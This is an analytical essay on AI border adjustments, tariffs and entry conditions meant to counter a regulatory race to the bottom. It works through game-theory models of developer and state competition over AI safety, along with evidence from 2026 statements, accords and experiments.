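# Border adjustments and the international race to regulate AI less

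## The problem, the proposed remedy and the terms needed

A border adjustment is a charge on imports that matches what domestic producers pay under a domestic rule. Governments have long collected sales taxes on imports in this way, and the European Union now does much the same for carbon emissions. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) became fully operational on 1 January 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*. Several writers have proposed related measures for artificial intelligence. A jurisdiction that holds its own AI developers to safety rules would impose charges on AI products from places that do not, restrict or refuse those products, or withhold computing hardware from those places. A government can gain, at least for a while, by regulating AI less than its rivals do, and these measures are meant to weaken that incentive.

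A government can have that incentive and still want safer AI. Suppose two states are each home to AI developers. When either state requires thorough safety testing, it lowers the risk of a disaster that could hit either of them, which is worth 2 units to each. The state requiring the testing loses 3 units to staff, fees and delay. If both require testing, each gains 4, loses 3 and ends 1 unit ahead. If neither does, both stay at zero. If only one does, it ends 1 unit behind and the other gains 2. Each state therefore does better by not requiring testing, whatever the other does, so both end at zero when they could have had 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures are invented, and real governments do not know theirs.

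The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an expert assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley summit. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that countries may face a trade-off between advancing their own AI industry and adopting safety measures that could slow it, particularly if they think other countries have not adopted comparable measures. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues more bluntly that all nations become more vulnerable when each races for advantage.

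### The vocabulary

In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. For example, when somebody uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a woman without her consent, the harm to her does not appear in the developer's accounts. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou suggested that governments tax harmful externalities so that the price of an activity includes its full cost. Carbon taxes are based on his idea.

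A *public good* benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. A lower chance that anyone uses AI to design a pathogen is a public good because, as Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, an attacker could release the pathogen far from where it was designed. *Free-riding* means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. For example, a country free-rides if it goes on burning coal while its neighbours cut their emissions. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) saw the effect of free-riding in the failed Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

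In a *regulatory race*, governments loosen, delay or withhold rules because rivals' rules are laxer. A ministry might, for example, shelve a testing requirement on learning that the country next door has none. Free-riding differs in that states can do it without competing. Governments in a race often fear *leakage*, the move of a regulated activity, or of its sales, to places with laxer rules. A developer might train its next model abroad and sell it back to the same customers over the internet. Leakage also occurs if the developer stays where it is and loses those customers to a foreign developer that never had to comply. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists data centres, model training, the ownership of intellectual property and reported profits among the things that AI firms could shift to escape a tax.

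A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best model a leading laboratory sells today is a frontier model, but in two years it probably will not be. Trager and colleagues instead define frontier AI by danger, as broadly trained models with capabilities sufficient to pose risks to public safety. Under their definition, a model remains a frontier model after better ones overtake it. A law that used their wording would therefore cover a growing number of models, while a law limited to the most capable models would stop covering models as better ones overtook them.

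*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI models. A cloud company that rents AI chips to a laboratory is selling compute. The compute used to train a model is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.7. A chip that performs 10^15 of these a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, and a large training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks. A *token* is the unit of text or other data that a model reads or produces. A short word such as "border" is usually one token, and a long or rare word is usually several. Developers commonly bill by the token, and token counts show how much customers use a model.

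### Where the models, the chips and the rules are

As of late 2026, AI models and chips come from a few countries, while the broadest binding rules come from elsewhere. Of the notable models of 2024, the latest year for which Bengio and colleagues give a count, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, although "notable" includes many models well behind the frontier. American companies design most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Christoph (2026) observes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that much of the world depends on a handful of jurisdictions for chips and cloud access. The United States has been tightening access to the best chips through a tiered export review, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Most risk management by AI developers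 was still voluntary in early 2026. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) ranks the EU's AI Act among the most comprehensive frameworks, and contrasts it with a more flexible American approach and with China's practice of including AI in its wider system of state oversight. South Korea's parliament passed a Basic AI Act in 2024, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation*. The EU buys most of its frontier AI from abroad, so its bargaining power lies in access to its customers.

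### The argument in five premises

The case for an AI border measure needs all of the following to be true, or near enough.

1. Competing developers under-invest in safety. Each spends less on testing and safeguards than would be best for everyone taken together, because part of any harm falls on outsiders and because a less careful rival may release first.
2. Competing governments under-regulate. They could make their developers do more, and they hold back for fear that business or strategic advantage would go to states with laxer rules.
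3. Officials can charge or check something measurable at the border. Ideally they would measure the *safety shortfall*, the gap between the safety measures that the importing jurisdiction requires and those that the foreign developer took. In practice they would probably have to use a stand-in: chips, compute, tokens sold, a test result or a certificate.
4. The pressure would change what governments do. Enough of them would adopt or keep safety rules to justify the cost of the measure, where they might instead retaliate or simply put up with the lost sales.
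5. The measure can be lawful. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised not to discriminate between one another's products, or against imports in favour of their own, and a border measure has to fit those promises or one of the exceptions to them.

"Under-invest" and "under-regulate" here mean investing and regulating less than would be best for all the states together, not less than is technically possible. Someone who thinks the risks are small can accept the whole framework and conclude that the right amount of regulation is modest.

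The claim about developers is separate from the claim about governments. If governments already correct their own developers' neglect, domestic law has solved the problem and a trade measure is unnecessary. Governments may also regulate lightly for reasons that have little to do with rivals, such as domestic lobbying or an honest judgement that the danger is remote. Removing their fear of losing business would not change those reasons.

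Some border measures depend more than others on measurement and on what foreign governments do. A charge requires a quantity to multiply by a rate, whereas a ban requires only a decision about whether to allow the product in. A charge that keeps domestic sales with developers who test their systems is useful even if no other country changes its laws. A tariff meant to make other countries change their laws fails if they do not, and the importing country's own consumers will have paid part of its cost. A determined government can impose an unlawful measure, but doing so gives its trading partners a justification for retaliating.

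### Adjustment, penalty and entry condition

A border adjustment charges importers the same amount that domestic producers pay under a domestic tax or permit scheme. Its purpose is to stop the domestic rule from shifting sales to producers who aren't subject to it, so the adjustment doesn't require the foreign government to change its laws.

A trade penalty goes beyond matching domestic costs because it is meant to make outsiders join. The Niskanen Center's *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club* explains that under Nordhaus's plan for a climate club, members would put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-member countries, regardless of how much carbon went into each product.

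An entry condition admits a product if its maker, or its maker's home state, has met a stated requirement, and otherwise excludes it, without setting a price. Trager and colleagues propose an entry condition under which participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from any jurisdiction that a new international organisation had not certified.

The two-state example shows why it matters which of these a government picks. Testing there cost a state 3 units and brought it 2, so the state lost by acting alone even though no customer had gone elsewhere. A border adjustment does not help, because there are no lost sales for it to win back. A penalty can help. If a state that tests imposes a penalty worth more than 1 unit on a rival that does not, the rival's free 2 units shrink to less than the 1 it would have by joining. Somebody still has to go first, since where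 no state tests, no state is in a position to punish the others for it. (The example also leaves out what the penalty costs the state that imposes it, which in real trade disputes can be a good deal.)

In a second case, testing costs only 1 unit directly, but a state that tests alone loses a further 2 units of sales to its rival. Going first again leaves it 1 unit worse off, but this time leakage is the only reason. An adjustment that prevented the lost sales would leave the state 1 unit better off, and it would then choose to test regardless of what its rival did. A charge on imports protects sales only in the home market, which is why some designs add a rebate on exports. The choice of instrument therefore depends on how much of the reluctance to regulate comes from fear of lost business and how much from ordinary free-riding.

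Writers on climate policy do not use these names consistently. The Cato Institute's *Are Carbon Border Adjustments Dream Climate Policy or Protectionist Nightmare*, a libertarian critique of all such measures, uses "adjustment" only for a charge equal to a domestic tax. It calls any charge based on differences in regulatory standards a tariff, arguing that nobody can easily quantify those differences and so nobody can equalise them. *Carbon Border Adjustments*, from Resources for the Future, uses the term more loosely, so that it can also cover fees that rise over time to discourage high-carbon imports.

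The strict usage is more useful for AI because it shows a difficulty that the climate analogy tends to hide. The AI safety measures that governments are adopting, according to Bengio and colleagues, are duties to evaluate models, disclose information, protect whistleblowers and report incidents. These duties cost developers money, but they have no tax rate or permit price that a customs office could apply to imports. A state that wanted a true border adjustment for AI would first have to put a price on something at home. Christoph suggests tradable permits for the compute used in high-stakes training runs, with developers who show stronger safeguards needing fewer permits per unit of compute.

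## How competition affects what developers spend on safety

A developer that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to a rival that did not wait. Bengio and colleagues count this among the reasons firms that invest heavily in reducing risk can fall behind. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how the pressure could spread. If one company cuts its spending on safety, security and impact evaluation to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to make the same cut. At the extreme, companies keep cutting until even the winner barely benefits from winning.

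The premise that competing developers under-invest in safety rests mostly on formal models. There is little direct evidence, and the models disagree on some points that matter for a border measure.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Much of the later work starts from a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses its level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

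A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is small, a weak team can win by being reckless.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = µ/(*en*), so teams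 choose that level, or complete safety if µ is at least *en*. With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everybody's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
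|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more hostility between teams never makes the race safer, and more teams nearly always make it more dangerous. The exception is that adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

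Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge increased the risk of disaster. When every team knows everything, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety below the leader's by more than the lead. The leader can therefore raise its safety to the lead divided by *e*, the point at which overtaking would just become worthwhile. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Two teams that know they are almost level take almost no precautions.

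The model includes only the competing teams, which lose nothing but the prize in a disaster. A team without rivals would choose complete safety because it would gain nothing by hurrying, so all the danger in the table comes from rivalry. A real monopolist whose product could harm strangers would still spend too little on protecting them, so the model understates the problem by leaving them out. But it probably also overstates the problem by assuming that the highest score always wins, which means a tiny cut in safety can decide the race.

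### A prisoner's dilemma that can turn into something else

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows what a remedy would have to change. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses to be careful, with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, or fast, with an 8% chance. A fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time, and if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. If either causes a disaster, neither gets the prize and each loses *D*.

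Take *D* = 100. If both are careful, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%. Each then expects half the prize in those cases and a loss of 100 in the other 3.96%, which comes to 48.02 − 3.96, or about 44.1. The same arithmetic fills in the rest of this table, which gives one developer's payoff:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 44.1 | 8.2 |
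| Be fast | 62.3 | 27.0 |

Going fast is the better choice in both columns, so both developers go fast and get 27.0 when they could have had 44.1. The two governments in the earlier example about testing rules faced the same prisoner's dilemma.

The result changes if a disaster hurts the developers more. Going fast against a careful rival adds 24.1 to a developer's expected winnings and 5.88 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so it is worthwhile only if *D* is below 24.1 ÷ 0.0588, or about 410. Going fast against a fast rival adds 24.3 and 5.52 points, which raises the limit to about 440. Between those two values, each developer does better by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. It is stable for both to be careful or for both to be fast, so each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 440, being careful is better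 whatever the rival does.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful is worth little because each developer gains by breaking it, so somebody has to change the payoffs. Suppose a developer that goes fast must pay a further 20 in border charges. Going fast then brings 42.3 against a careful rival and 7.0 against a fast one, in both cases less than being careful would bring. The charge must be at least 18.8 to make being careful the better choice against either rival. That is a lot to collect if the countries imposing it account for only a third of the prize. They can never collect more than their market is worth to the developer, because the developer can leave.

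In the assurance game, the developers mainly need to be able to trust each other. At *D* = 425, a charge of 1 is enough to rule out the bad outcome, and a credible inspection of the rival might also be enough. Above *D* = 440, these two developers would be careful without a border measure, although they may still ignore harm to other people.

A *D* of 410 is more than four times the whole prize. Few companies could lose that much money, since a bankrupt company doesn't pay the rest of what it owes. But people who think a disaster might kill them could well consider it that bad. The thresholds depend heavily on how much speed helps. If a fast developer beat a careful one only 60% of the time, the thresholds would drop to about 103 and 113.

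In this example, if both developers start out fast, *D* = 100, and only one government requires its developer to be careful, the chance of a disaster falls from 15.4% to 9.8%. This one-sided regulation reduces the domestic developer's payoff from 27.0 to 8.2 and raises the foreign rival's from 27.0 to 62.3.

### Slowing down only if the rival does

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same three ranges in a much richer model. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, and each can watch the other. The firms' top speed is 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

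The outcome depends only on the constant disaster rate that would make racing as unattractive as it is under the actual, changing risk. If that rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. In between, both are equilibria. This middle range has width (1 − *g*)β, so it is wide when a rival's progress does a firm a lot of damage. It was narrow in the two-developer example, but nothing suggests that it has to be narrow in general.

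One numerical case sets α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The disaster rate is 0.9, in the middle range between them. For each unit of its initial profit, a leader earns 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races too. The leader therefore gives up the safer course for about 1.5% more, although both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

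*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models firms that can stop but cannot start again. When the risk is low compared with the profit from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms suspect strongly enough that their rival is a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even though two rational firms would both rather have stopped.

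### What rivals know about one another

The 2013 model's finding that knowing rivals' capabilities increases danger does not hold generally. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model's structure and applied it to two states building a dangerous military technology. They replaced the rule that the highest score always wins with one in which a higher score only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the limiting case of complete decisiveness. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. The reduction in competition has the stronger effect unless the race is highly decisive, so open knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than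 private knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a historical example of how ignorance can cause harm. American physicists worked on the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help if he had known the Germans would fail.

The papers by Fudenberg and Koh instead concern whether a firm can see what its rival is doing now. AI companies keep their newest models internal for some time before release. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before anyone notices. At some levels of risk, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is below a certain limit. But faster detection isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, at middling levels of trust, faster detection tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first, and stopping becomes sustainable again only when detection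 is faster still. For a border measure, a certificate that shows how a developer is behaving is therefore likely to be more useful than one that ranks how capable it is.

Safety also depends on the size of the leader's lead. In the 2013 model, a wide lead gives the leader room for precautions. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, similarly find that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes the race safer, while a small one can make it more dangerous. The laggard's response is less predictable. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this work, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Governments that withhold chips from a bitter rival to widen their lead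 may therefore not make the race safer.

### How large the effect might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much difference competition makes. He models three laboratories during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. His starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule held all three laboratories to the same pace, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

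Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. Laboratories acting together would accept the delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, while a laboratory in the race would require a cut of 8.3 points. Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.50 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for commercial leadership.

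Gan's figure of 7.5 follows from an assumption about how fast laboratories race, which nobody has measured. He assumed that racing laboratories put half of their compute into capability research, then set the strength of competition in his model to produce that share. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the requirement falls from 8.3 to 1.7 points, and the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Competition raises the risk in both cases, but this model can't establish by how much.

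In his comparison, if one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule on its own, the other two cut the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Restraint by one developer therefore reduces the risk in this model, and its rivals slow down too, though not to the pace of the common rule.

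Safety spending and speed are also separate problems. In Gan's baseline, each laboratory devotes 5% of its compute to safety. When Gan raises that share to 25% for all of them, they respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. With the same share and a common pace, it would be 4.1%. On this account, a border measure that required evidence of safety work but ignored speed would lose some of its benefit to faster racing.

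### Evidence from an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people race for money. They analysed 338 participants, matched in pairs, who chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development over at least five rounds. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps, compared with 1 for Safe, and had a higher immediate payoff. But each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

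The data did not support the predictions the two researchers had registered in advance. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90% played Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%, and a person's general taste for risk did not predict the choice. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to play Unsafe just after their opponent had done so, and that those who were behind played it more often than those who were ahead.

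This fits the idea that developers cut corners in response to one another, but the support is weak. The researchers found the pattern only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they kept the competition the same in every group, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without a rival. Players who chose Unsafe also risked only their own winnings. Participants who took chances that freely with their own money might take at least as many with other people's, but the experiment did not test that.

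### What developers said and signed in 2026

The heads of several AI companies have described their position much as it appears in the models. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

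In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

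These statements are some evidence for the premise, because executives rarely volunteer that their industry is moving faster than it should. But a developer can make them without committing to anything, and it would say that it prefers joint restraint in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. The difference is whether it would slow down too once its rival had, which can't be determined from a statement. Amodei's emphasis on enforcement suggests that he does not expect goodwill to be enough. Critics of the proposals have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbent firms and their profits, which would give those firms another reason to ask for it.

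At the end of that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not mention the speed of development. In his model, the accord can lower risk by improving safety work, but each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Several leading developers had already adopted common safety measures voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well such measures work in the long term.

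### Whether customers, courts and accidents reward safety

Competition can also push developers towards safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Jensen and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. A developer in such a market loses little by being careful and may even win. The two-developer example rules this out by assuming that the faster developer wins 80% of the time.

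Competition encourages developers to spend on safety mainly when their customers would bear the harm. A bank that buys an AI system will pay for one that does not leak its records or invent figures. It has much less reason to pay extra for a system that refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues observe that private incentives to invest in safety weaken when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Competition therefore does more to improve reliability than to reduce the large, shared risks that most proposals for border measures address.

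Liability covers some harms that customers ignore. In the example it raises *D*, so a court that made developers pay for the damage they caused could move them out of the prisoner's dilemma. With an 80% advantage to speed, the sum required was more than most companies could afford, but with a 60% advantage it was only slightly more than the prize. Liability should therefore work better where being first matters less. The claimant must also be able to show which model caused the harm, and the defendant must have assets that the court can reach, which a foreign developer may not have.

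An accident could make developers either more or less cautious. If it convinces them that the danger is greater than they thought, the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that a safe pace becomes easier to sustain. If it mainly reveals that a rival has been cutting corners, the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests that other developers may do the same.

These objections narrow the premise but don't refute it. Competing developers probably spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders, especially where a small lead decides who wins, but they may spend about the right amount on faults that their customers notice. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* acknowledges that developers may have some profit motive for safety if the market demands it or if they fear costly regulatory action. How much they fear it depends on how willing regulators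 are to act, and regulators also have to consider foreign competitors.

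## How competition affects what governments require

Other states can discourage a government from regulating its AI developers in three ways. The government may free-ride, because it will enjoy much of the safety that other states' regulation produces. It may fear leakage, in which developers, investment and sales move abroad. Or it may fear strategic defeat, in which a rival state uses better AI to gain a military or political advantage. A border adjustment mainly addresses leakage, so it offers little to a government that mainly fears strategic defeat.

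### Five equal states

Suppose there are five equal states. A safety rule costs the state that adopts it 10 and reduces the worldwide harm from AI by 40. The states share that harm equally, so each rule is worth 8 to every state. A state that regulates alone pays 10, gets 8 and loses 2 overall, while the other four each gain 8 without paying. If all five regulate, each pays 10, gets 40 and gains 30 overall. But any one of them could still gain another 2 by dropping its rule, because it would save 10 and lose only 8. The incentive not to regulate comes entirely from free-riding here, since no business has moved.

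Now add leakage. Whenever some states are strict and others lax, business worth 5 moves from the strict states to the lax ones. The strict states share the loss equally, and the lax states share the gain. Each state then ends up with the following:

| States that regulate | Strict state, no leakage | Lax state, no leakage | Strict state, leakage | Lax state, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
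| 1 | −2 | 8 | −7 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 3.5 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 14 | 24 | 12.3 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 32 | 20.8 | 37 |
| 5 | 30 | – | 30 | – |

A state deciding whether to regulate compares the strict figure in one row with the lax figure in the row above. If the other four already regulate, it gets 30 by joining them and 37 by staying out, so regulating leaves it 7 worse off. Without leakage, it would be only 2 worse off. The states gain nothing as a group by competing for the other 5, because it only moves between them, and no state gets it when all five are lax.

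An adjustment that kept all the business in place would only reduce the net cost of regulating to 2, so these states would still need a penalty or an agreement. But the agreement would not have to include all five. Two states that could hold each other to a deal would each end up 3.5 ahead with leakage and 6 ahead without it, even if the other three contributed nothing.

The result is different for a state that bears more of the harm. A state that bore 30% of the world's harm would gain 12 from its own rule, so without leakage it would regulate alone and end up 2 ahead. If it also lost 5 of business, it would end up 3 behind, so an adjustment that prevented the loss would change its decision. With these figures, an adjustment would do the same for any state that bears between 25% and 37.5% of the harm. A state with a smaller share would free-ride even if its business were safe, and one with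 a larger share would regulate even if some business left. A border adjustment is therefore most likely to make a difference for large economies.

### Whether one lax state can undo the others' work

In the example, each rule removes 40 of harm whatever the other states do, so world safety depends on the sum of their efforts. Safety can depend on efforts in other ways. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an imaginary island where each citizen builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the island's safety depends on the weakest effort. He contrasted this with missile defence, where one successful shot protects everybody, so only the best effort counts.

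If safety depends on the weakest effort, the five states face a different problem. Suppose that the whole 200 of harm disappears if all five regulate, and none of it does otherwise. Once four states have rules, the fifth gains 40 by adding its own and pays 10, and it would not give up that net gain of 30 to win 5 of business. But a state that regulates while others don't pays 10 for nothing, so if all five start out lax, none wants to go first. This is again an assurance game, now between states. If the fifth state can't afford its rule, the other four would do better to pay for it than to spend money on a trade war. Each would pay 2.5 and still be 27.5 ahead after the cost of its own rule.

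If only the best effort counts, one state's effort can be enough. If that effort costs 10 and removes all 200 of harm, the state gains 30 even if it acts alone. Some state will therefore probably act, and the others' free-riding will do no harm beyond a dispute over who should pay.

AI regulation includes all of these cases. Reducing fraud with AI tools depends roughly on the sum of countries' efforts, since each country that restrains its own developers prevents some of it. Finding a new way to make models refuse dangerous requests depends more on the best effort, provided the inventors publish their technique. Preventing AI from helping someone design a pathogen depends largely on the weakest effort, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards. If a developer publishes such a model for anyone to download, stricter rules elsewhere come too late to keep it from attackers.

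The weakest effort that matters here is the weakest among states whose developers can build a dangerous model, and as of late 2026 there are few such states. A country with no rules and no frontier developers does little harm unless developers move there. Leakage is therefore more than a commercial problem for this kind of risk, because a single developer's move could add a state with weaker rules than any already in that group.

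### Fear of falling behind a rival state

American politicians often argue against regulating AI by warning of strategic defeat, and Abiri collects many examples. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Companies have made the same argument. OpenAI warned the administration that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state AI laws could weaken both American competitiveness and national security.

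Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to take the lead in critical AI technologies. When Chinese regulators finished their rules for generative AI in 2023, they dropped a proposed licensing requirement but kept security assessments and controls on political content. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's leniency may give its firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri concedes that the Chinese evidence is circumstantial because policy debates in Beijing are closed to outsiders.

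This fear can outweigh the others. Suppose one of the five states believes that losing its lead would cost it 50, and that a safety rule raises the probability of losing it by 20 percentage points. The rule then has an expected cost of 10 on top of its direct cost, which is also 10. Charging foreign developers for access to customers does not change this added cost unless the charge slows the rival down.

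Abiri's main argument is that the fear is mistaken. He writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up oversight for speed gets a lead that lasts months. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, drew the opposite conclusion in November 2026, when he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A short lead may still be worth having if it brings a decisive military advantage, but nobody knows whether it would.

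Abiri also argues that good regulation seldom slows innovation and that investment flows towards regulated markets. If he is right, governments fear a cost that hardly exists, and a border adjustment would compensate their developers for losses they are not suffering. Persuading governments of this would take fewer resources than an adjustment. An adjustment could still help politically, though not economically, if it reassured a nervous legislature enough to pass a law.

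He adds that the argument from rivalry survives because it serves companies that prefer freedom to accountability and politicians who prefer simple stories. This is a problem for his own evidence, because if officials talk about China to justify what lobbyists want, their speeches don't show that rivalry with China caused the policy.

### Whether lax or strict rules spread

Some writers expect lax rules to spread because developers can move. The United Nations University warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may take their work elsewhere, though its article gives no example. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, see a trade-off instead of a simple race. Companies can play governments off against each other when national rules differ, but if each government closes the gaps by insisting on its own rules, companies face many incompatible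 systems. The three writers think this may push countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules within clubs, while the high stakes and differing interests of the wider world pull states towards isolation.

Strict rules can spread too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the name "Brussels effect" to the way EU product standards become worldwide ones. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, lists the conditions for this. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to regulate and a willingness to set high standards. Producers must be unable to move their business away from that market, and making a separate version for it must cost more than applying the EU standard everywhere. Companies then adopt the standard globally and voluntarily. Other governments may also copy the law. Apple and Google adopted the standards of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, across their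 businesses, and the GDPR inspired laws in California and Brazil.

Whether AI meets the last condition probably depends on the rule. A developer can apply a label or a content filter only for Europeans, but it can't so easily train a second frontier model for them. A rule that affects training, or testing before any release, is therefore more likely to change what the rest of the world gets. The developer could also withhold the model from Europe. Abiri cites a 2023 Reuters report in which OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if the rules proved too hard to follow. OpenAI stayed, but a threat to leave can influence a law even if the company doesn't act on it.

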